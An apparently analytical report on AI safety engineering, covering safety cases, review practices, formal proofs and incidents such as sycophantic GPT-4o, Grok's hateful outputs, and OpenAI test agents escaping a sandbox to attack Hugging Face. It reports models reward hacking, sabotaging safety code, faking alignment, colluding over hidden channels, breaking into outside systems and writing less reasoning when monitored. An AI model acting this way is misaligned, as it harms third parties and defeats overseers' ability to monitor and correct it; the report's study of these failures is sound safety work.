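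In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini added another use for good engineering practice. Because it aims to avoid and remove faults, it is evidence about whether a program has any faults at all, rather than about how often a faulty program will fail. A developer might reasonably become confident that a short program for cutting an AI agent off from the internet has no faults. Nobody expects to reach that confidence about a large language model, because there is no complete statement of correct behaviour to compare it with.

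A safety case brings such evidence together in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The UK Ministry of Defence moved towards this approach when it simplified its standards for buying software, relying less on prescribed practices and asking contractors for a "software reliability case" for each system they delivered.

For a public chatbot, a safety case might claim that releasing the model will not give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. The developer would then break this down into smaller claims, each with its own evidence:

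- The safeguards block requests for such help. In three million varied test requests, the model never gave it.
- Determined people cannot easily get around the safeguards. An outside team spent 200 hours trying and failed.
- The company would notice a new way around them quickly. In a drill, staff found a planted one and restored the older filter within an hour.
- The public gets the version that the testers had. The version-control records match.

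A critic can challenge each of these claims separately. If the outside team had worked only in English, for example, the second claim would be too broad, and the developer would have to narrow it or commission more tests. If the developer had said only that it "followed best practice", the critic would have much less to challenge.

Safety cases also have weaknesses. The developer writes the argument, chooses the evidence and usually wants to release the system. Littlewood and Strigini complained that most attempts to combine different kinds of evidence about dependability were informal and often unconvincing. Writing the argument down makes gaps easier to see, but someone still has to find the missing evidence.

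Developers can make a safety case easier to argue by relying less on the complicated part of the system. British nuclear inspectors would not let a plant's designers assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who needed a lower risk had to add separate protection. An AI developer can similarly limit what an agent can access, so that the safety case depends less on the agent's good behaviour.

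Adding safeguards helps less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. Butler and Finelli calculate that if three versions of a program each fail once in a million runs, and fail independently, a system that follows the majority will fail about three times in a trillion runs. In an experiment they describe, researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. A disguised request that gets past one AI filter may likewise get past the next.

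### Do software safety standards work?

Industries such as aviation and nuclear power have had software safety standards for decades, but the evidence on whether these standards work is disappointing. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway observe that software in aviation has a good safety record but that little is known about whether the standards work, "or even what that means".

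Aviation's record alone cannot show whether software standards work, because nobody builds similar airliners without a standard for comparison. Airlines also have trained pilots, backup equipment and independent accident investigators, any of which may account for some of the safety record. And a standard could be said to work if it prevents more accidents than no standard, more than a cheaper standard, or enough to justify its cost. Airliners had already relied on software written to such standards for decades when Graydon and Holloway's workshop met in May 2014 to discuss how the standards could practicably be assessed (Graydon and Holloway, 2015).

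Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 article is harsher. Standards usually recommend stricter practices for more critical software, as the general industrial standard IEC 61508 does. Littlewood and Strigini considered this reasonable in principle, but found "little hard evidence of the effectiveness of those practices". Users of IEC 61508 could not agree on what following it implied about a system's reliability. The aviation standard DO-178B also required a very expensive kind of test coverage that studies had yet to show was worthwhile.

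*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical category of software, while accepting that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. Some researchers think standards should call for more measurement. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, although doing so will often be impractical. A developer that merely follows a standard may therefore miss a practical way to reduce risk. This is a good reason for an AI guideline to call for failure rates where developers can measure them, even if it has to rely on prescribed practices elsewhere.

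The standards may still work, but nobody can say with much confidence which of their requirements matter. Copying all of them into AI guidelines would therefore probably add some expensive requirements that achieve little. Littlewood and Strigini regard the failure to record how well different methods worked as a major missed opportunity. AI developers could avoid repeating that failure by publishing which practices caught each serious fault and which missed it.

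### Evidence from software and machine-learning teams

Most of the evidence about how AI teams work concerns quality and speed rather than safety. Serban, van der Blom and colleagues (2020), in *Adoption and Effects of Software Engineering Best Practices in Machine Learning*, surveyed 313 practitioners about 29 recommended practices. Larger teams tended to adopt more of them. Teams were more likely to follow practices specific to machine learning than traditional software practices. The researchers could use the practices a team had adopted to predict how its members rated the quality of their software and their ability to trace how they had produced a model.

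These ratings are opinions, and a team that has worked to adopt a practice may want to believe in it. A well-funded team might also adopt more practices and build better software without one causing the other. The survey did not count accidents, and it took place before AI agents wrote much code.

More recent data show what can happen when a company has less human review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes). The study covers 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting it, relative to colleagues whose use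 of AI had not changed.

Output roughly doubled, from 21 to 44 pull requests per active developer per month. AI alone accounted for somewhere between a 1.5-fold increase and the full doubling. Over the same period, the share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the work, and the share they reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

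The share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. By these measures, quality did not drop suddenly, even though the company had much less human review.

This evidence does not show that human review is unnecessary for safety. He and colleagues point out that their measures miss incidents, defects that nobody reversed, and code that is becoming harder to maintain. Developers chose when to adopt AI, and the company may have applied its label for AI-written changes more often to safer ones. Reversals also depend on someone noticing a problem. Engineers will soon reverse a change that breaks the login page, because customers complain, but a change that stops a monitor from recording an AI agent's actions may go unnoticed for months.

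Human code review is also becoming less thorough at other organisations, including AI developers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations, 179 of which are prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no detectable use of AI, and this share barely changed after early 2024. They typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-assisted changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for other changes.

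These figures show that a guideline requiring "human review" can remain in force while reviewers pay much less attention, although they do not show that the unreviewed changes did harm. A more useful guideline would name the changes that a person must understand before they take effect, such as those to monitoring, access controls and the scoring procedures used in training. Automated reviewers could handle more of the other changes.

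### Proof instead of testing

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input to a program, whereas tests cover only a sample. Writing such proofs for real software used to take experts years, so developers rarely did it. AI has greatly reduced the work involved. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) described a project in which Anthropic and its partner Theorem had Claude prove security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026), the proofs total 180 million lines.

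The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds automatically generated inputs to open-source software to see whether it crashes. Claude turned tests of this kind into proofs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 of the small test programs that feed inputs to the libraries. The proofs show that each program will exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

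The 3/*n* limit does not apply to proofs, because a proof does not generalise from a sample. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no problem for which proofs already did. Proofs now seem to give that assurance for narrow properties such as "this program never crashes".

Their main reservation still applies. A proof is about a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and the real product may differ. Claude's proofs assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, so a flaw in a real chip could still cause a crash. The proofs also don't show that a library gives the right answer, so a program that always displayed the wrong photograph could satisfy all of these properties.

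Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, make a similar point about a smaller project, in which an Anthropic engineer had Claude formalise some of the company's code and received 16 changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company does formal verification, accept that the bugs were real but deny that such a run establishes that the code is correct. As proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove.

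For AI developers, this makes proof most promising for the ordinary software around a model. A developer could try to prove that an agent's sandbox never opens a network connection, or that a server never sends model weights to an unauthorized account. It is much less clear what a developer would prove about the model itself, because harmful advice has no formal definition.

### Can a well-run process build the wrong system?

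The main objection to relying on engineering practice is that it helps developers build what they intended, which may be the wrong thing. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to answer medical questions and scores each answer by how satisfied the patient is. The chatbot learns to reassure people, including some who should go to hospital.

Every practice described above could fail to catch this. Reviewers find no fault in the code, which calculates satisfaction correctly. The regression tests pass because they measure satisfaction too. The staged release goes well and monitoring shows excellent ratings, because patients like being told they are fine. A proof that the scoring software works as specified would not help either. Good engineering might even increase the harm, by letting the company serve more patients and release new versions faster.

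The objection is correct, and no guideline should treat an orderly process as proof of a safe system. But good engineering practice helps a company correct the mistake after someone discovers it. Suppose a hospital notices that several seriously ill patients arrived late because the chatbot had reassured them. If the company has good records, it can find out when the scoring procedure changed, restore an earlier model and add urgent cases to its regression tests. A company without records may not know which of fifty changes was responsible, or whether it still has a safe version to restore.

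This reply depends on somebody noticing the fault, and the company's own measurements are unlikely to reveal it if they have the same fault as the training. A guideline can therefore apply separation of duties to the goal as well as to the code. In the example, doctors who had no part in designing the score would read a sample of conversations, including the highest-scoring ones, and judge whether each patient received good advice. The doctors may make errors too, but these are less likely to match the errors in the satisfaction score.

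The case for good engineering practice is weakest when a model behaves well only while people are watching, or when its first serious failure is irreversible. Independent reviewers might then see nothing wrong until it was too late to roll the model back. Limits on what a system can do are more useful against such failures than a better release process. A developer that is unsure of an agent's goals can deny it access to the internet, its own weights and the controls of the software that monitors it, and relax those limits only as the evidence improves.

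## What do AI incidents reveal about lapses in engineering practice?

In the best-documented AI incidents of 2025 and 2026, the developers had tests, reviewers and monitors. Usually these checks did not cover the part of the system that failed, or they raised a warning that nobody was required to act on. In two of the cases below, staff noticed something wrong before the worst of the harm occurred.

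### A flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

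The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One rewarded the model during training for answers like those users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests and safety tests, had experts talk to the model, and tried it on a small number of users. The automated test results looked good and the trial users liked the model. But none of the tests that informed the release decision measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some experts said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the good results, and later said this was "the wrong call".

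The user trial was a weak safeguard because, like the new reward, it measured whether people liked the answers. The experts' unease was the only independent evidence, and OpenAI had no rule that gave it much weight.

Monitoring and rollback worked better. By Sunday 27 April staff could see the model was not working as intended, and that night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI gave no estimate of how many people had taken bad advice in the meantime.

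OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to announce even subtle updates. It also said problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, could now block a launch even when the user trial went well. This rule would have helped in April, but OpenAI did not specify in the announcement who decides when the experts' judgment conflicts with the numbers.

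### Grok's repeated failures

xAI's chatbot Grok replies to posts on the social network X. In May 2025 it repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, and it questioned whether six million Jews had died in the Holocaust. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt. The company already reviewed changes to the prompt, but someone had circumvented the review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The review was therefore a rule that employees were supposed to follow, and the software did not enforce it.

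xAI promised to publish its system prompts, to prevent employees from changing them without review, and to have a team watch for bad answers around the clock. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

Grok failed again within two months. Late on 7 July, an update to another part of the code brought back instructions that xAI had stopped using. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". It also repeated a phrase popular with neo-Nazis more than 100 times in an hour, according to the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2025), which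 16 members of Congress signed.

xAI looked for the cause by testing the instructions separately. Willison (2025) reproduces the explanation from Grok's account on X, which blames three lines, including one that told Grok to reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging. These lines led Grok to match the tone of the thread it was answering, even when the thread was hateful. xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

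The May repairs were mainly meant to stop employees from tampering with the prompt, but the July fault came from a code update. Reviewing the prompt can't catch such a fault if other code adds instructions afterwards. It would be better to test the complete system on hostile threads before every update, whichever part had changed. The members of Congress asked xAI what tests it ran before its May and July updates, and whether those tests had shown any signs of antisemitism. The remedy depends on the answer, because a company without a suitable test needs to write one, while a company that ignored a bad result needs to change who approves releases.

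### Rewarding a model for cheating

xAI could easily remove the faults in Grok's instructions once it had found them, but a fault in training can be much harder to fix, as Anthropic researchers showed in an experiment in November 2025. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's training, choosing tasks they knew a model could cheat on. One way to cheat was to end the program early with a signal that every test had passed.

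The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. When they asked it to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. In about half of its responses to simple questions about its goals, its private reasoning involved pretending to share its developers' aims.

After ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved on agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps with software tools. A developer that tested the model only in chats would have concluded that the training had fixed the problem.

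Preventing the cheating worked, and so did more varied safety training. When the model was told during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated almost every time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%, perhaps because the model no longer learned to associate cheating with bad intentions. Anthropic has since used this method in training Claude.

The experiment harmed nobody, and its conditions were partly artificial, since the researchers taught the model how to cheat and picked tasks vulnerable to cheating. Still, it gives developers a reason to read high-scoring attempts during training, because a cheat that looks like a harmless bug in one coding task may change how the model behaves elsewhere.

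### OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment without permission and broke into outside systems, mainly those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were trying to cheat on the test. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models obtained credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories from Hugging Face, but did not affect OpenAI customers' data.

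OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the tests:

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised communication channel, and cases of forbidden internet access | Work continued |
| 27 June | A security monitor raised an alert, which responders traced to the test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
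| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had compromised an internal service | OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it | OpenAI asked the next day whether the attack had affected its own data |
| 19 July | Another security alert | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and connected them to the attack on 20 July |

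Nearly eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the decision to stop. Staff had seen early signs, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' communication channel or understand its significance. They therefore treated the outage as a security fault in one service and repaired that service. Without an agreed rule on when to report strange behaviour by a model, the company could miss the pattern even if each team made a defensible decision.

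OpenAI also ran the tests without many of the safeguards that it uses for customers. It had a good reason to remove some of them, because a developer needs to measure how well a model can hack before releasing it, and can't do so if the model refuses the task. But software that reads a model's reasoning and alerts staff would not have lowered the model's score. OpenAI already had such monitors on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these tests. An OpenAI employee says in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) that models being evaluated ran on a separate system that nobody monitored by default.

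OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring methods with the incident in mind. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June the on-call staff who received one let the test continue.

The defences were also not independent enough. Defeating one control helped the agents get past others, much as versions of a program that share a weakness can fail together. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer and former OpenAI contractor, told Booth that sandboxes, the restricted environments in which developers run untrusted software, are "notoriously insecure". Nuclear plants, by contrast, often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet. OpenAI now accepts that it should never assume any single control is fully robust.

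The repairs that OpenAI announced in August cover each of these lapses:

- Monitors must read the model's reasoning in all training and testing that involves tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model that took part in the attack.
- Risky tests run in separate virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls.
- Staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.
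- New rules will set out when to escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.
- Training rewards models for recognising an impossible task and stopping safely.

The 30-minute rule is probably the most useful of these changes for other developers to copy. Staff now need a reason to continue a test, whereas in June the default was to let it run. The rule also has a trigger and a deadline, so an auditor with access to the logs could check whether staff followed it. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models while it made these changes, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

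### Security failure or alignment problem?

Observers disagree about what caused the incident. Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that OpenAI disabled its safeguards, set up its containment badly and then described an ordinary control failure as proof of its models' power. She quotes the security expert Dan Guido, who called the incident "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". On this view, lawmakers should require incident reports, independent audits of testing practices and security standards for internal tests. Klonick thinks these rules make sense even for people who do not expect AI to go rogue.

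Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, takes the opposite view, arguing that OpenAI is wrong to see its problem as "mostly prosaic". He argues that the models had learned to pursue success by any available route, and that stronger containment would have hidden this tendency without removing it. In an earlier post, *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, he said developers must fix the training itself, but admitted that nobody knows how. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* similarly calls the case a textbook example of an AI pursuing success in ways its creators did not intend.

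Some of the disagreement is about what counts as misalignment. In *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge said that the models never abandoned the goal OpenAI had set them but pursued it in an unexpected way, which is reward hacking. He saw no sign that they were pretending to follow one goal while pursuing another. Reward hacking is less alarming than a model with secret aims, but it is still a fault in the model as well as in the system meant to contain it.

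Klonick wrote in July, before OpenAI published its investigation, and some of the later evidence weakens her account. OpenAI found that this sort of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had rewarded it. One agent that was supposed to rebuild a piece of software copied the original and received a high score. OpenAI also says it had tested the sandbox beforehand and that the agents used flaws nobody knew about, so Klonick's phrase "someone left the door open" is not quite fair.

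The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. They found that around 1,200 agents had used the unauthorised channel to help each other cheat and that 700 had joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents tried to disguise their cheating from the automatic scorer but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

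Other findings support the engineering explanation. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their channel. The test therefore gave persistent models many problems that may have had no honest solution. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that Anthropic found similar causes for its own models' escapes, including small operational mistakes and tasks that were too hard or impossible. OpenAI later found that giving a model ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure during the test more than 100-fold.

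That last result is less conclusive than it looks, because instructions may suppress a tendency in one setting without removing it, just as chat-style safety training did for Anthropic's experimental model. A more informative experiment would put the same models in a sealed copy of the environment and change one condition at a time, such as whether the tasks are solvable or whether the model may give up without penalty. Researchers would count every attempt to break the rules, including those the controls blocked. If the attempts nearly disappeared once the tasks were fair and the instructions clear, and stayed rare on unfamiliar tasks, the engineering explanation would be much stronger. If they continued, better containment would only hide the models' tendency to break rules.

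OpenAI could also train two otherwise similar models and remove the rewards for cheating from one of them. If only the model rewarded for cheating attacked the infrastructure, that would be strong evidence that the rewards caused the attack. OpenAI's finding that cheating increased during training doesn't show this on its own, because a model also becomes more capable as it trains and may simply get better at finding shortcuts.

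For now, poor engineering better explains why the attack reached other companies and lasted so long, while training better explains why the models attempted it. Developers should improve containment and monitoring now rather than wait for a solution to the training problem. But a guideline that requires stronger containment should also require developers to record and investigate blocked attempts, because they might otherwise assume a model is well behaved when containment is only blocking its attacks.

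### The cases that nobody sees

Most of what outsiders know about these incidents comes from the companies responsible. METR and Redwood Research had unusual access, but their agreement with OpenAI limited their review to the agents' behaviour, and almost all their data came from 7–13 July. Greenblatt says that OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned repairs were outside the review's scope. The review therefore did not check the engineering lapses described above, and the evidence for them is mainly OpenAI's own account.

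Companies also choose which incidents to disclose, within the few legal duties that apply. From mid-May 2026, OpenAI's agents reportedly made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki. OpenAI had known about the incident for weeks when outside researchers published the evidence. It had not disclosed the incident because it considered it similar to ones it had already shared, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI was still notifying others whom its models had affected less seriously, and that the company said neither it nor the industry has a standard for reporting misalignment found during training and testing. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that other websites, which OpenAI had not named, were also affected.

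A count of published incidents may measure openness more than safety. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public sources, of which 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. These counts do not show that Anthropic's models misbehave seven times as often, because a company that did not investigate or publish incidents would have no cases on the list.

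There is also no count of near misses, or of lapses that did no harm. OpenAI's experts were right to feel uneasy about the GPT-4o update, but the company had released several major updates to that model in the previous year. If the experts had felt equally uneasy about the harmless ones, blocking every launch that made them uneasy would have caused several needless delays. Similarly, the alert of 27 June looks decisive in hindsight, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar alerts its staff correctly dismissed.

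More consistent records would make both judgements easier. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what incident reports should contain and what information developers should keep for investigators. Developers could also publish how many severe alerts they received, how many proved real and how often staff stopped the activity in time. Those figures would show whether an ignored warning was a rare mistake or the company's normal practice.

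## Which safety lessons carry over from one architecture or task to another?

Incident records help other developers only if the lessons apply to systems unlike the one that failed. Guidelines have the same problem. Their writers learn from one generation of models, and developers apply the advice to the next, which may perform different tasks or have a different architecture (the network's design and how it computes an answer).

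A lesson carries over when the facts it depends on are still true of the new architecture or task. Lessons about process, such as recording every change and testing before release, depend mostly on the fact that engineers make mistakes, forget what they changed and overlook side effects. Lessons about training apply only to systems that learn from a score. Lessons about a particular design apply only to systems that share it, so advice to read a model's written reasoning is useless if the model does not reason in writing.

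Process lessons should therefore apply most widely, but they are also the least informative. "Test before release" applies to a chatbot, a self-driving car and a team of AI agents, but does not specify what to test for in any of them. OpenAI tested its flattering GPT-4o update before release, but did not test it for flattery.

Lessons about rewards also carry over. In 2016 OpenAI trained a small program to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners and rewarded it for points instead of for finishing the race. It learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and outscored human players without completing the course. Today's language models have a very different architecture, but they cheat on programming tests for much the same reason. The remedies are less general, since some depend on what a system can do. For example, Anthropic's method of telling a model during training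 that cheating is acceptable works only on a system that understands instructions.

### What recurs across many systems

Microsoft's red team attacks the company's own products to find their weaknesses. By October 2024 it had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 generative AI products, as Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) report in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. Some of these products were bare models, and others were applications built around a model.

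Many of the weaknesses had little to do with AI. One video-processing application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common media program, so an attacker could have reached internal systems by uploading a specially made video. The repair, familiar to any software company, was to update FFmpeg and cut it off from the network. Simple attacks often worked as well as sophisticated ones that need full access to a model's internals.

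Safety training carried over less predictably. One model usually refused illegal requests typed as text, but often complied when the team wrote the same kind of request on an image. Yet Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models had safety training only in English, and their refusals carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. It would have been hard to predict both results without testing. Larger models also brought new weaknesses, because they follow instructions better, including malicious ones, and understand encoded text that smaller models cannot. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe selected cases, so their experience is good evidence that these problems recur, but not of how common each is.

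The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute covers two years of testing, beginning in November 2023, on more than 30 systems from many developers. In every system, the testers found a universal jailbreak, an attack that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. But some systems were much harder to break than others. An expert needed ten minutes to get one model to answer requests about biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

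In data from a public attack competition, more capable models were not reliably safer, and differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The institute thinks the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the company puts into them. This supports the view that process matters across architectures, but the effort has to cover each subject, because a model with strong defences against biological misuse was often much easier to break on others. Some good practices, such as monitoring, also stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights.

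In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's released models, after relaxing some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models and found that no model did best on every test. The Claude models were very good at following the developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but were generally easier to jailbreak than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. On tests of whether models make up facts, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. Models that reason before answering tended to do best overall, but in tests for scheming, or secretly working against what people want, Opus 4 did worse with reasoning switched on.

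Anthropic tested OpenAI's models and found none seriously misaligned, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). The o3 model was the most robust, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped with misuse more readily.

These comparisons also show why a test may not carry over. In one, OpenAI's testers had found conversations that made OpenAI's own models disobey, and then replayed them word for word to Claude. Claude's good score may mean it is more obedient, or only that different conversations would make it disobey. A developer can borrow another company's test, but still needs people to attack its own system from scratch.

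### From one agent to a team

Companies increasingly split jobs among several AI agents, but a model that behaves well alone may behave worse in a team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of the same model, using five Claude models, two software tasks and ten consulting proposals.

In one software task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Even with no false alarms, the average cost would be

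(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445.

The agents had to choose between saving lives and saving money, because no program could meet both goals. In one arrangement a single agent did the whole job, and in the other a manager agent divided it among eight coders. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for the single agent. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. In the other software task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A developer therefore could not have predicted a team's behaviour from the model's capability or from the gap on a different task.

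Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility. Each coder finished its own part, and the teams were less likely to run the whole program on real data, notice the missed patients and try to fix the fault. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but they explained the news results less well.

The attempted remedies are a good test of whether process lessons carry over from people to agents. Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better, but unevenly across models. A written safety specification from the manager also helped inconsistently. In the software tasks, only the lead and the specification together helped reliably,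 and even then an eight-point gap remained for one model in the news task. This combination also worked best on the consulting proposals for Claude Opus 4.1, where the gap was clearest.

Clear responsibility for the whole system carried over better than peer review, one of the most trusted practices in software engineering. The experiment used only Claude models and forced a conflict between safety and cost, so the size of the gap may differ in ordinary work.

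Agents that work for different people have further problems. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared groups in which each user had a separate agent with groups that shared a single coordinator. They ran 77 scenarios in four settings, with up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. The separate agents generally produced worse results for the group. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5.

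| What the users shared | Separate agents compared with one coordinator | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 30% against 64% of the best possible value | A lead agent told to rank jobs by value |
| A queue for code changes before a deadline | 81% against 92% of the best possible value | Telling every agent the order of priority |
| A fully booked clinic | 70.5% against 84.3% of urgent patients seen in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | Stricter booking instructions, which raised success to 95.3% |
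| A group order or travel booking | Honoured a user's special request about half as often | Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages |

A remedy that worked in one setting could fail in another. Having a lead agent greatly improved how teams used a shared computing budget, but letting only a lead check out a group order was barely better than rerunning the failed attempts. In the clinic, Opus 5's agents did better when they could not message each other. The causes of failure also varied. As the teams sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders, other agents nearly always sent the special request to the agent that checked out, but that agent often paid before the message arrived.

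Most of these failures are poor service rather than dangerous behavior, and a group can score lower without any agent misbehaving. But some agents did misbehave. OpenAI's models and Alibaba's Qwen often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, which Opus 5 never did. Developers should test agents in the arrangement they will run in and retest when it changes, because a good result for one agent, or for a team on a different task, is weak evidence of how they will do in that arrangement.

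### When models stop reasoning in text

Current models can do only so much computation in a single step, so on hard problems they write down intermediate results and read them back, as Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* Because of this limit, people can follow a model's reasoning by reading that text, called a chain of thought. OpenAI's repairs after the Hugging Face attack depend heavily on monitors that read chains of thought.

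Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, set out five conditions for this kind of monitoring:

- The model writes out its reasoning and needs the text to solve hard problems.
- The text is in language that people can read.
- The text reflects how the model really reached its answer.
- The monitor recognises harmful behaviour when the text reveals it.
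- Reading the text catches more than watching the model's actions would.

The first condition is already weakening. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was substantially harder to monitor than earlier models and could do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Gizmodo reported that in one test, telling the model about the monitor could be enough to make it write much less. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have reported similar concerns about their newest models. Journalists reported that Astra has a "recurrent depth" design, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly before the model writes anything, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Davies and Bearman know of no frontier model that has been confirmed to reason entirely in its internal states.

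Astra also broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests. A model can therefore appear better behaved while becoming harder to check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not show that the model is reliable in every setting.

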